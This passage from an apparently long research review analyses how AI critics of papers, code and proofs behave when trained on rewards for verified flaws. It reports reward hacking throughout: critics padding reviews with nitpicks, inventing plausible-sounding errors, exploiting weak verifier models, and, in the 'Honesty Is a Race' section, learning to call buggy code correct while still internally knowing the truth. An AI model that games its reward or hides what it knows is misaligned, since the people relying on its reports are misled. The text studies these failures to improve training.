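The comparison with PaperCritic is less favourable. The two copies had the same training apart from the severity model, and the copy without it covered roughly two of the six reference flaws per paper instead of three. So leaving severity out of the precision term probably did make the copy miss some serious flaws. Oddly, its precision went up. It may have written shorter reviews that included only the serious flags most likely to be correct, but Ryu and colleagues don't report how many flags it wrote.

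The table also doesn't report separately whether flags are correct and whether they are substantive, the two parts of precision, and this could hide a large shift toward nitpicks. For example, PaperCritic's flags could be 47% correct and substantive, 10% correct but minor and 43% false, while the figures for the copy without the severity model could be 53%, 40% and 7%. Both sets of numbers fit the table, but the second critic's share of nitpicks would be four times as large, with trivial flags replacing false ones and precision almost unchanged. The table is equally compatible with the opposite shift, from trivial flags to false ones.

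A bigger problem is that this copy still had ample incentive to report serious flaws, because the reference list in its recall term contained only substantive flags. The table starts from a review that has eight flags, six of them correct, and covers three of six reference flaws. It shows how the score changes if the critic adds one more correct flag.

| Added flag | Full reward | Without the severity model |
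|---|---|---|
| A nitpick | −0.029 | +0.009 |
| A serious flaw on the reference list | +0.105 | +0.118 |

Without the severity model, a nitpick earns a tiny bonus instead of a small penalty. The serious flaw still earns about fourteen times as much as the nitpick. Under a plain count of verified detections, each would earn 1.

The copy had also gone through the same fine-tuning, where every example was a substantive flag. Its prompt required each flag to pose a "moderate to significant risk" to a main claim or its central evidence, and excluded minor presentation issues. This training and prompt might keep a critic reporting serious flaws for a while even if the reward did not depend on severity. The result therefore shows that a trainer can remove one of several pressures toward severity without reducing the critic to nitpicking, but it doesn't show what happens when there are no such pressures.

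### Without matching, and without correctness

Removing the reference list from the reward had a much larger effect on recall. When rewarded for precision alone, the critic covered about 10% of the reference list, or well under one flaw per paper, although 65% of what it wrote was correct and substantive. The expected-reward calculation predicts this result when adding a flag less certain than the rest lowers the critic's score. The severity model was still in place, so rewarding severity does not stop a critic from leaving out most of the serious flaws.

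The copy without the correctness model failed in the opposite way. Its recall was slightly higher than PaperCritic's, but only 13.1% of its flags met the standard, a lower share than before reinforcement learning. The reason is fairly clear, because the severity model is instructed to assume that a flag's factual premises are true. A false claim that the invented trial had no control group would get a high severity score, since the flaw would be devastating if it were real. A trainer who tries to prevent nitpicks by rewarding severity alone will probably get a critic that makes alarming but false accusations.

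The correctness model didn't have to be very good. Ryu and colleagues trained it to imitate GPT-5.4, and its scores on held-out flags correlated with GPT-5.4's at only 0.41. But when they used the same small model without that training, its scores had essentially no correlation with GPT-5.4's, and the resulting critic got a smaller share of its flags right (20.4% precision) and found fewer serious flaws (33.6% recall).

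The last row of the first table shows the result of training with an answer key instead of a judge. A flag counted toward precision only if it matched the reference list. Recall stayed close to PaperCritic's, but precision fell by more than half. One likely cause is that the list is incomplete. A real flaw missing from the list earned the same reward as an invented one, so the critic had little signal for learning to tell them apart. An answer key of planted errors would have the same weakness for any paper that already contained other flaws.

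### More flags, but also more serious ones

Reinforcement learning with the full reward increased the average number of flags per review from 6.58 to 8.86. The flags also became longer, and the average review more than doubled in length.

The increase in flags was not inflation, because the number of serious flaws kept up with it. Graders checked at most the first eight flags of each review, an average of 5.80 after fine-tuning and 7.98 after reinforcement learning. Multiplying these averages by precision gives about 1.3 correct and substantive flags per review before reinforcement learning and 3.8 after it. Minor or false flags fell from about 4.5 to 4.2 per review. By this standard, almost all the extra flags were useful, and the doubling of recall suggests that they weren't just the same few criticisms reworded.

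Ryu and colleagues also trained the same fine-tuned model with other rewards, which had different effects on the number of flags. When the reward came from a judge that compared the whole review with a set of human criticisms and was told to penalize repetition and generic complaints, the average fell to 5.02. When the reward was word overlap with the reference flags, the average rose to 8.74, nearly as high as PaperCritic's. So reinforcement learning doesn't by itself increase the number of flags, and a reward that doesn't measure whether flags are correct can produce a high count.

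Ryu and colleagues also tried rewarding flags one at a time, which is closer to the scheme in the earlier calculation. The critic wrote a flag, received a reward, and then decided whether to write another or stop. The reward was −1 for a false or repeated flag, −0.25 for a correct but minor one, and 0.1 for a correct and substantive one, or 1 if it matched a reference flaw the critic hadn't yet covered. Stopping earned a reward of 1 if the critic had covered the whole reference list and a penalty of up to 0.5 if it hadn't.

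The critic trained with an explicit penalty for nitpicks did worse than PaperCritic on both measures, with a precision of 42.3% and a recall of 42.8%. This is only weak evidence against penalizing nitpicks, because the critic also had to learn a different way of writing reviews. But it suggests that an explicit penalty isn't much better than F1, which already lowers the score for every minor flag.

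### "Can you" and complaints about notation

The training also changed how PaperCritic wrote. Ryu and colleagues read its flags and identified three recurring patterns. The last two columns give the difference, in percentage points, between PaperCritic's flags that contain a pattern and those that don't.

| Pattern | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Matches a reference flaw | Correct |
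|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Can you" | 0.0% | 71.9% | +6.0 | +15.5 |
| "But it is unclear that" | 0.3% | 41.9% | +7.1 | +10.8 |
| Inconsistent notation or equations | 0.3% | 9.5% | −12.5 | −25.1 |

"Can you" became more common because a critic who asks for evidence makes fewer claims that could turn out to be false than one who says the method doesn't work. In one flag on a paper about defending against backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model), the critic asked for quantitative evidence that the method worked as described. The grader found the flag correct, and it matched a reference concern. For the invented trial, the equivalent would be "Can you show that the two hospitals had similar death rates before the trial?" That's a good question, and arguably a better flag than asserting that the hospitals explain the result.

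But the same habit could also produce safe requests that fit any paper, like the complaint about unrepresentative samples in the earlier calculation. The higher rate of reference matches suggests that PaperCritic's requests weren't mostly generic.

The notation complaints are more worrying because they look like the drift toward nitpicks that people fear. Flags about notation and equations became about thirty times as common, and an inconsistent symbol is usually a small flaw that a reader can check against the text. But these flags were correct less often than the critic's other flags, so many of them were false rather than nitpicks. In one case, the critic objected to an equation in a reinforcement learning paper and proposed a correction identical to the original. It also claimed that the supposed inconsistency affected the paper's mathematical constraints, which made the complaint sound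 substantive.

It's unclear why such flags spread under a reward that should have discouraged them, and Ryu and colleagues leave the question to future work. Perhaps the small correctness model was bad at reading equations and approved too many of these flags. The software that converted the PDFs into text may also have garbled symbols, misleading the critic and the correctness model in the same way. More than 90% of PaperCritic's flags, however, were about something else.

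### How much the results can bear

Each row in the results table comes from a single training run. Ryu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by resampling the 100 test papers, but this doesn't show how much the scores would vary if they trained the same critic again. The 5.4-point difference in precision between PaperCritic and the copy without the severity model could easily be noise. The fall in recall from 51.4% to 10.3% without matching is much too large to dismiss as noise. Training an eight-billion-parameter model on the full reward also raised both precision and recall, so the main result doesn't depend on a single run. However, the team reports the ablations only for the smaller model.

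GPT-5.4 graded the original flags, supplied the judgements that the correctness model learned to imitate, and scored the finished critics. A critic could therefore raise its score by learning GPT-5.4's particular mistakes. When Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model from another company, graded the reviews instead, PaperCritic's scores hardly changed. Five of seven experts also preferred PaperCritic's reviews to those of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the two strongest untrained models in the comparison. Neither check covered the copy without the severity model.

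Judging correctness is also difficult for models in general. *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with the same first author, compared eight models with human experts at judging whether a reviewer's criticism had a false premise or a reviewer's question was already answered in the paper. Agreement was only moderate, with kappa scores of 0.3 to 0.4, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.4 seems to do better in PaperSound-23K, but the tasks and measures differ.

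PaperSound-23K also doesn't label whether a flaw is checkable. Substantive flags about broken derivations and missing controls count equally toward recall, so PaperCritic's recall would still have gone up if it had learned to find many more broken derivations and somewhat fewer missing controls.

Some evidence suggests that learning to find one kind of flaw can help a model find others. Ryu and colleagues gave PaperCritic 100 contracts containing 298 planted conflicts with the law, along with the relevant legal excerpts, which made the conflicts fairly easy to check. PaperCritic, trained only on machine learning papers, found 37.3% of the conflicts, while the untrained model found 15.0%. This fits the case in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model where effort on one task makes another easier. However, the improvement carried over from judging research to checking text, which is the less worrying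 direction.

### Other trained critics of papers

In *ReviewRL*, Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025) come closer to rewarding only what a rule can check. They trained a model to review a paper and rate it. A rule can compare the rating with the average human score but can't measure the review's quality, so they added a judge model that compared the review with a reference review. They then trained a copy without the judge, rewarding it only for an accurate rating and the right format.

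The text of that copy's reviews was no better than after fine-tuning alone. Another model scored its analytical depth at 3.96 out of 5, compared with 3.99 after fine-tuning alone and 4.18 with the full reward. For useful suggestions, the scores were 3.90, 3.97 and 4.12 respectively. Rewarding the checkable part therefore left the rest roughly unchanged. This is mild evidence against the idea that an unrewarded part of a review must get worse, but the full training lasted only 15 updates, and a decline might take longer to appear. A rating is also a poor stand-in for a checkable flaw, and Zeng and colleagues didn't measure severity or count flags.

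*REMOR* (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2025) trained critics with a reward that measured what share of a review's sentences contained criticism, suggestions, examples and so on, and added a score for overlap with the wording of the paper. The reward did not test whether a criticism was correct or serious. One version set the weights to match human preferences between reviews, which gave the overlap score 8.67 out of a total weight of 9. That critic's reviews were "too long and redundant", because a review can only overlap heavily with a paper by repeating much of it, so the reward in effect favoured length. A version with equal weights produced comments that Taechoyotin and Acuna judged direct and concise.

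The number of flags can also fall sharply. *GoodPoint* (Mun, Jung and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a model on reviewers' criticisms that ICLR authors, in their replies, had accepted and either promised to act on or deferred to future work. It then trained the model on pairs of better and worse feedback, without reinforcement learning. Some of the worse examples were real criticisms that a model had rewritten to focus on peripheral or stylistic matters, so the training directly discouraged nitpicks.

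The untrained model wrote 20.85 flags per paper. Fine-tuning cut this to 4.15, and the second stage raised it to 5.71, close to the human average of 5.66. Mun and colleagues measured quality by the share of flags that matched a criticism several human reviewers had made and the paper's authors had accepted. This share doubled from 6.9% to 13.8% after fine-tuning, then fell to 9.3% after the second stage. The untrained model was evidently padding its reviews before it had received any reward for verified detections.

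The shorter reviews may still leave out more of the serious flaws. Mun and colleagues scored five randomly drawn flags from each model's review, which makes the comparison fair per flag but ignores most of what the untrained model wrote. Recall rose from 8.4% to 11.2% after fine-tuning, but these figures apply only to the samples. All twenty of the untrained model's flags might include more of the important problems than the four that remained after training. Mun and colleagues note that the lower counts could mean lower coverage.

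Author replies have another weakness as a reward. Authors can easily accept a complaint about a wrong total and promise to fix it. They have good reason to dispute a claim that their whole comparison is invalid, and they couldn't repair the trial with two hospitals by revising the text. A critic rewarded for authors' agreement will therefore often get no reward for finding a serious design flaw. There is a hint of this in the new kinds of feedback from the fine-tuned model, where the gains were concentrated in requests for experiments on more datasets. The second stage spread the gains to other topics, including theoretical soundness.

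Several newer critics have rewards that affect the number of flags more directly. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) appears to be the clearest case. It combines similarity to a reference review with a penalty for text that is too short or too long. The penalty should limit padding, but it doesn't depend on what the critic leaves out. *ProReviewer* (2026) includes a completeness score that requires at least one strength and one weakness. A second weakness adds nothing to that score, but the critic has to find a fault even in a flawless paper to meet the requirement. Other scores, given by a model judge, reward technical depth and criticism tied to specific content. *REM-CTX* (2026) gives equal weight to the overall quality of a review and to how well it uses the paper's figures and information about novelty.

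### The missing experiment

We found no experiment that rewards a critic of research papers only for mechanically confirmed flaws and tracks how serious its flagged flaws are during training. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), a survey of the field, describes REMOR's mixed reward and CycleResearcher, in which a model trained to imitate human scores rewards another model for writing papers. Neither system rewards a model for finding confirmed flaws.

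Much of the material for such an experiment already exists in PaperSound-23K. A trainer could remove both the severity model and the reference list, and replace the correctness model with scripts that confirm particular errors. Ryu and colleagues did not report removing the first two together. The critic would have to start without fine-tuning on serious flags and with a prompt that doesn't ask for them. Someone would also have to label the flaws in the test papers as checkable or not, and grade the severity of every flag at several points during training. Without these labels and grades, a critic could start flagging arithmetic errors instead of missing controls, and the overall scores might not show the change.

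## Training experiments with critics of code and proofs

Programs and proofs are easier to check than research papers. Anyone can run a program on an input and see whether it fails, and mathematicians usually agree on whether a step in a proof follows.

### CriticGPT and its planted bugs

To train CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. In one example, a function that should have made n separate lists instead made a single list with n references to it, so a change made through one reference appeared in all of them. The team also asked the contractors to run a critic on the altered code and check that it missed each bug at least once in three attempts.

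The same contractors then compared four critiques of the altered code, one of them based on their own description of the bug. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated whether each critique caught the planted bug, missed any clear and severe problem, contained at least one nitpick and contained at least one invented problem. They also gave an overall rating, which the reward model learned to predict. Their instructions were to give higher overall ratings to accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques without nitpicks. Raters could therefore mark a critique down for nitpicks even if it caught the planted bug, so CriticGPT's reward was not a count of verified detections.

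OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that CriticGPT, trained with this reward, produced fewer nitpicks than ChatGPT. Human critics produced far fewer than either model. People who edited CriticGPT's drafts produced fewer nitpicks and invented problems than CriticGPT, but more than people working alone.

Both models caught many more planted bugs than the human critics. On naturally occurring bugs, raters' overall preferences were closer:

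| Comparison | Share of comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person | 62.8% |
| A person with CriticGPT against a person alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% |

The teams' critiques were more comprehensive than those of people working alone, but not more so than CriticGPT's alone. The people mostly kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments and seldom added their own, so their contribution was largely filtering. Filtering removes nitpicks with fairly little effort if the reader can recognize them.

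One published example shows why a filter is useful. The task was to open a file only if it was inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the path began with those characters, so a file in "/safedir2" would also pass. CriticGPT caught this security hole. It also objected that the code opened files only for reading, and warned that this could create "unintended vulnerabilities". McAleese and colleagues note that CriticGPT overstated the severity of its other comments, which suggests that a critic's own severity labels are an unreliable basis for a reward.

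### Longer lists

Throughout the project, critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug and also more likely to contain a nitpick. Some of this would happen even if the critic's standards stayed the same, because each extra claim is another chance to do either. Suppose each claim independently has a 10% chance of hitting the planted bug and a 30% chance of being a nitpick. A critique with three claims catches the bug 27% of the time and contains a nitpick 66% of the time. With ten claims, the figures are 65% and 97%.

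Raters recorded only whether a critique had at least one nitpick, so a critique with one and a critique with nine could get the same rating. The finding is therefore weak evidence for flag inflation. It shows the downside of a longer list but not that training lengthens the list, and training seems to have shortened CriticGPT's.

McAleese and colleagues made the length adjustable with a procedure they call Force Sampling Beam Search. It works on a critic that has already finished training:

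1. The program makes the critic start a flag by quoting part of the code, and samples four ways of continuing.
2. The reward model scores the four critiques, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program makes the critic add another flag to each of these, again in four ways, and repeats this until it has done four rounds and collected 28 critiques.
4. It picks the critique with the highest total of the reward model's score and a fixed bonus for each quoted passage.

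Suppose one critique has two flags and a reward model score of 1.0, and another has five flags and a score of 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per flag, the short critique wins 1.2 to 0.9, but with a bonus of 0.3, the long one wins 1.9 to 1.6. The bonus is the same for a security hole and a badly named variable, so only the reward model's score can discourage nitpicks.

McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, at which CriticGPT averaged two, three, four and five flags. The same procedure applied to ChatGPT gave four to seven flags and made its critiques more comprehensive but never very precise, so a good reward model does not fully replace training the critic. They don't claim to know which setting helps human raters most, because finding out would require repeating the whole data collection for each setting.

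### The errors that contractors rarely planted

In these experiments, the result closest to the feared neglect of serious flaws appears in an appendix to the CriticGPT paper. Relative to ChatGPT, the critic without the search procedure did better on planted bugs than on natural ones. McAleese and colleagues explain that it had learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. The expected-reward calculation predicts such omissions when an answer key seldom lists a kind of flaw.

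There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The planted bugs were more severe on average than the natural ones, so the types that CriticGPT dropped may have been mostly minor. CriticGPT had also received less training than the production version of ChatGPT, and it had higher precision and recall on natural bugs than a version of ChatGPT trained for a similar time. The paper doesn't break the omissions down by severity, which would be necessary to test the prediction.

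CriticGPT also kept some ability to find problems in work other than code. The team ran it on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, a second rater who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who had no critique marked flawless answers down that far only 6% of the time. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticized. Even so, a critic that could find only planted coding bugs would probably not have reached 24%.

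### Later code reviewers

OpenAI's next code reviewer has more context. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a version trained as part of GPT-5-Codex, which can read a whole code repository and run programs. They want it to make the comments that maximize:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

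A plain count of verified detections omits the time needed to check each comment. Suppose a comment about a typo is 98% likely to be correct and saves its reader one minute, but takes two minutes to read and check. Its value is negative even if the critic is certain. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook. A serious bug might save days, so it can be worth reporting even when the reviewer is unsure. The formula describes the comments the researchers want, but it is not necessarily the reward they used in training.

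One team that trained a code reviewer accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for fewer useless comments, reasoning that developers will stop using a noisy reviewer. Human evaluators judged its comments on open-source code incorrect or unimportant less often than those of GPT-5, which had seen only the changed lines. GPT-5 also found many high-impact problems but raised many false alarms. Part of the improvement came from the reviewer's extra context and tools, and further training on code review added to it.

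In use, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This rate is a useful check on whether comments are worth acting on, but a corrected typo raises it as much as a repaired security hole.

Trębacz and colleagues also argue for using separate critics in training and in daily use. When a critic's output is used to reward a model that writes code, they want the critic to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it raises more false alarms. A critic that writes for people should raise fewer false alarms, even if it misses more mistakes. Long lists of minor flags are therefore a problem mainly for critics whose output people have to read.

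### A proof verifier that could invent its reasons

CriticGPT's raters looked at the flags themselves. A cheaper option is to reward a critic for its final verdict. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to read a competition problem and a proof, describe what was wrong with the proof and give it a score. A complete proof should get 1, a proof with minor errors or missing details 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error 0. Mathematical experts scored a sample of model-written proofs in the same way. The verifier's reward was:

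R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

Here s′ is the verifier's score, s is the experts' score, and R_format is 1 if the response has the required form and 0 otherwise.

The issues that the verifier lists appear nowhere in this formula. Suppose the fourth step of a proof divides by something that could be zero, and the experts give the proof 0. A verifier that also gives it 0, but because of an imaginary gap in the second step, earns the full reward. Shao and colleagues recognized the problem and added a second check:

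1. They trained a first verifier with the reward above.
2. Experts rated its analyses. If every reported issue was unfounded, the analysis got 0, and if only some were, it got 0.5. An analysis with no unfounded issues got 1, as long as its wording was accurate and its score fitted the issues it reported.
3. They trained another model, the meta-verifier, to predict these ratings.
4. They trained the verifier with the meta-verifier's rating as an extra factor in the reward.

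The meta-verifier's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs, and the verifier's scores were as accurate as before. The improvement in the analyses is probably real but may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because the same model supplied both the reward and the final measurement. Training could have taught the verifier which unfounded complaints the meta-verifier tends to accept.

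The starting figure of 0.85 suggests that most of the verifier's analyses were well founded, even though it was rewarded only for its verdict and could have invented all its issues. Finding a real error may be the most reliable way to get the score right. So a critic won't necessarily exploit a loophole in its reward to the full, at least in a training run of this length.

The new reward still has gaps. Under its instructions, the meta-verifier judges only the issues an analysis reports. If the analysis reports none, the meta-verifier should treat it as reasonable, even when the proof contains obvious errors. The table shows what the verifier would earn on a proof with two fatal errors if the meta-verifier followed its rules perfectly.

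| Issues reported | Verifier's score for the proof | Factor for the score | Factor for the issues | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One imaginary error | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One fatal error and one imaginary error | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One fatal error | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One fatal error and five real but trivial slips | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The verifier is not penalized for omitting a second fatal error or for listing trivial slips. The meta-verifier addresses false flags, but it neither discourages nitpicks nor rewards a complete list of flaws.

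### Verdicts and reasons

One advantage of rewarding a research critic for its verdict is that an expert's verdict can reflect flaws no script could confirm. If experts rejected the invented trial because of the two hospitals, a critic rewarded for agreeing with them has some incentive to notice the hospitals. But it would get the same reward for rejecting the paper over the total of 101. A critic rewarded for confirmed reasons would get credit for finding the wrong total even if it had no bearing on the verdict.

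Shao and colleagues' meta-verifier also checks whether the score fits the reported issues. A rejection based only on a wrong total should fail this second check and lose half the reward. The check requires a model that can tell a minor issue from a fatal one, so the reward again depends on a learned judge of severity. Such a judge seems feasible for competition proofs but would be harder to train for confounds in a drug trial, because the experts who supply the ratings would disagree more.

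Later proof verifiers differ on this. *ProofVerifier* (2026) rewards a yes-or-no verdict and adds a judge of fluency to keep training stable. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses a meta-verifier to compare the whole analysis with an expert's, so that the verifier has to do more than guess whether the proof is right. It then accepts a proof only if it passes eight separate checks, since a single check may miss a subtle error. *LeanPRM* (2026) gets a label for each step from proofs written in Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. With step labels, a trainer can check where a verifier thinks the proof fails, which is harder to guess correctly than a yes-or-no verdict.

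### When only one verdict can be checked

An experiment on code comes much closer to rewarding verified detections. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained two small coding models to judge short Python functions, half of which contained a planted error. The model could call a function correct, or call it buggy and supply an input meant to make it fail. Calling it buggy earned a reward of r if a program confirmed the failure and nothing otherwise. Calling it correct earned b whether or not it had a bug.

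This is equivalent to the earlier scheme with a penalty for rejected flags. The training algorithm only compares each answer's reward with the average for the same function, so subtracting b from every reward doesn't affect training. After the subtraction, a clean verdict gets 0, a confirmed bug gets r − b and a rejected one gets −b. With r at 1.5 and b at 0.5, the threshold is one third, as before.

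Reporting bugs earns more reward on average when pr is greater than b, where p is the model's initial rate of success at proving a bug. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this in seven settings, which also included logic puzzles and school arithmetic. No run collapsed where pr exceeded b. They define collapse as giving the honest response to at most 20% of the items where the easy answer is wrong. In six of the seven settings, they found a lower reward at which every run collapsed. Just below the threshold, some models got better at proving their answers fast enough to avoid collapse.

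A collapsed critic of code calls almost every buggy program correct, but it may still be able to tell buggy programs from correct ones. In one set of logic puzzles, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations could still identify the truth after the model had stopped reporting it. Raising the reward for catching bugs helps only up to a point. At three times the threshold, the two coding models called only 45% and 52% of the correct programs correct.

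These results support the part of the calculation about penalties. A critic that often fails to prove its flags can learn to give clean verdicts instead, even on work it could have faulted. But every planted bug had an input that would expose it, and before this training both coding models could already find such an input in more than 70% of attempts. The hospitals flag, by contrast, had a 0.09 chance of being confirmed. If the result extends to flaws that are this hard to confirm, a critic under the same penalty would learn to call the invented trial sound, but nobody has tested this.

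### Rubrics and what they leave out

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* what can happen when the checker is good but its list of criteria is incomplete. They trained models to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a weighted list of criteria such as stating a particular fact or advising the user to see a doctor. A verifier model checked which criteria an answer met, and the reward was their weighted share of the rubric.

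With a weak verifier, the models learned to exploit its mistakes. A panel of three stronger models checked the criteria that the verifier newly marked as satisfied in medical answers. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The verifiers often gave credit for part of a requirement or for a remark on roughly the right topic. Such mistakes would matter for a critic scored against an answer key, because the verifier might accept "the groups may not be comparable" as a match for the two hospitals.

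The strong verifier solved only part of the problem. On medical questions, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answer 85.8% of the time, but the same kind of judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answer 78.4% of the time. On average, the answers had become more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and nearly three times as long. The best result without the rubric came from science questions with the strong verifier, where the trained model still won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model.

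Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the composition of the rubrics is the cause. About 90% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or other faults. Listing the facts an answer should include is easier than listing every way it could mislead. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, each condition had only one training run, and the judges were language models.

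These models write answers, not critiques, so the results apply only partly to critics. A count of verified detections resembles a rubric made up entirely of things to include. Neither accounts for the reader's time, and a perfectly accurate checker would not change that. The loss of accuracy is less likely to carry over, because a trainer can penalize a critic for each rejected flag, whereas these rubrics hardly penalized false statements. The experiment also has no equivalent of a critic having to leave out a design flaw in order to report something easier.

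### Which predictions these experiments test

Only CriticGPT's omissions directly test the prediction that trivial flaws will replace fatal ones, and those omissions lack severity labels. CriticGPT and the later code reviewer both test the prediction about quantity, but their training was designed to discourage nitpicks. They show that a trainer can prevent flag inflation, but they don't show what would happen if critics were rewarded on a plain count. The rubric experiment is also relevant to quantity, by analogy. DeepSeekMath-V2 tests none of the three predictions directly. It concerns whether a critic's reasons are real, which matters for quantity only when the extra flags are false. Only Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment tests whether a critic will pass flawed work as sound, and it uses flaws that a checker can confirm.

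## What critics find when they are told to look for checkable errors

A user can restrict a critic to checkable errors without training it, by telling it to report nothing else. Studies that do this show how many checkable errors papers contain and how many of those matter. Some also compare what the same model reports under different instructions. These studies can't show what a critic would learn from being rewarded for finding checkable errors.

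### 2,500 published papers

Bianchi and colleagues told their GPT-5 checker to report only objective mistakes, such as wrong calculations and invalid derivations, and to ignore experimental design, novelty and writing quality. One call listed mistakes, and a second removed any that looked false and marked those that might be substantive. The team ran the checker on 2,500 papers from ICLR, NeurIPS (another machine learning conference) and the journal TMLR. It flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers and an average of 4.66 per paper. Just over half of the flagged mistakes were in mathematics.

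A critic rewarded for each confirmed flag could therefore earn rewards on almost every paper, however good or bad the study's design. Most of the flags would be minor. Members of the team confirmed 263 flags in a sample of 60 papers and called 86 of them (33%) substantive. Their definition of substantive is fairly loose, since it includes mistakes that could confuse a typical reader in a non-obvious way. One paper overstated the size of a public dataset by a factor of 100, and the reviewer called this substantive because it could mislead people, whether or not any result depended on it.

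The 33% figure is probably too high for published papers in general. Bianchi and colleagues drew the 60 papers from those in which the checker had flagged at least one possible substantive mistake. By their figures for each venue, only about 27% of the 2,500 papers qualified. In the rest, the checker flagged only issues it classified as minor.

The human reviewers called 24 of the 187 confirmed mistakes that the checker had labeled minor, or 13%, substantive. Correcting for this, roughly 19% of all confirmed mistakes would be substantive if that rate and the confirmation rate also hold for the other papers. A critic rewarded equally for each confirmed mistake would then earn about four fifths of its reward from minor ones.

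The checker and the human reviewers agreed on whether a mistake was substantive in 225 of the 263 cases. This is more agreement than CriticGPT's exaggerated warnings would suggest, but the checker was not rewarded for calling a mistake substantive.

Bianchi and colleagues think the lack of an immediate fix can also indicate a more serious mistake. They asked GPT-5 to propose corrections for 240 confirmed mistakes, and it returned "No immediate fix" for 33 of them. This sign would separate the invented trial's wrong total from its recruitment flaw, but it would miss the swapped digits in the death count, which are as easy to correct as the total.

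### Planted errors under three prompts

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested how instructions change what a critic finds. The team had a language model plant 357 errors in copies of 30 recent preprints, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. The errors were of four types (citations, numbers, mathematics and "general issues") and three levels (subtle, clear and blatant). Each altered copy contained one error of each type. The team also kept a clean copy of every paper to see what false flags the critics raised.

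The "general issues" were closer to proofreading errors than to flaws in study design. They included typos, broken references, contradictions between sections and claims that went beyond the evidence. In one astrophysics paper, the model changed "effect" to "affect". In another, it added a mention of preliminary checks that appear nowhere else in the paper.

The levels mostly describe how obvious an error is, not how much it harms the paper's claims. Critics usually found blatant errors more often than subtle ones. But they found subtle general errors, such as typos, more often than clear general errors, such as the imaginary preliminary checks (54% against 41% in astrophysics, 71% against 45% in machine learning). A reader can spot a typo within one sentence but has to search the whole paper to notice that evidence is missing. So even without a special reward, critics catch some trivial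 slips more reliably than some more serious inconsistencies.

The team compared twelve reviewing systems, and ran some of the models with three different prompts:

- A one-sentence prompt asked for a referee report.
- A 471-word prompt named the kinds of error to look for, with brief examples.
- A prompt of almost 6,000 words gave detailed instructions for checking mathematics, numbers and citations, along with a checklist for general issues.

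The table shows the percentage of planted errors each model found with the one-sentence, 471-word and long prompts, in that order. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. Here it ran Claude Opus 4.7 and could also execute scripts.

| Field | Model | Mathematics | General issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.5 / 52.4 / 55.0 | 48.8 / 44.4 / 58.1 |
| Astrophysics | GPT-5.5 | 73.8 / 90.5 / 75.6 | 66.7 / 68.9 / 72.7 |
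| Astrophysics | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4 / 40.5 / 45.2 | 26.7 / 11.1 / 35.6 |
| Astrophysics | Claude Code | 19.0 / 71.4 / 71.4 | 44.4 / 33.3 / 55.6 |
| Machine learning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.0 / 86.4 / 77.8 | 66.7 / 61.4 / 68.9 |
| Machine learning | GPT-5.5 | 77.8 / 91.1 / 91.1 | 68.9 / 75.6 / 84.4 |
| Machine learning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.1 / 80.0 / 62.2 | 28.9 / 35.6 / 57.8 |
| Machine learning | Claude Code | 24.4 / 73.3 / 71.1 | 55.6 / 62.2 / 75.6 |

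Across all four error types, the long prompt raised detection for every model in both fields, although GPT-5.5 gained less than a point in astrophysics. But on the clean copies, the long prompt roughly halved the number of flags about general issues. For GPT-5.5 on machine learning papers, the total number of flags fell from 131 to 69.

The lost flags were of the most reliable kind. Adjudicators judged only 3% of general flags false, compared with 30% of mathematics flags in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. (The adjudicators were language models, and on general flags they agreed with each other only moderately.)

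Mathematics is easy to check in principle, but the models were often wrong about it. In the expected-reward calculation, this means a high v and a low p. At most a third of the mathematics flags on machine learning papers were right, so with a penalty of 0.5 the average flag would earn a reward of about zero.

### Displacement or a different task

At first, the halving seems to show that demanding mathematical and numerical checks pushed out correct criticism of other kinds. Some of the flags on clean copies may even have been about study design, because the team sorted every flag it counted into one of the four types, and "general issues" was the only natural place for such flags.

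With the same prompt, the critics wrote fewer general flags but found more of the planted general errors in all eight comparisons in the table, with clear gains for three of the four models on machine learning papers. Nobody graded the severity of the flags that disappeared. Whether losing them made the reviews better or worse depends on whether they were mostly requests for a longer discussion section or objections to the choice of controls.

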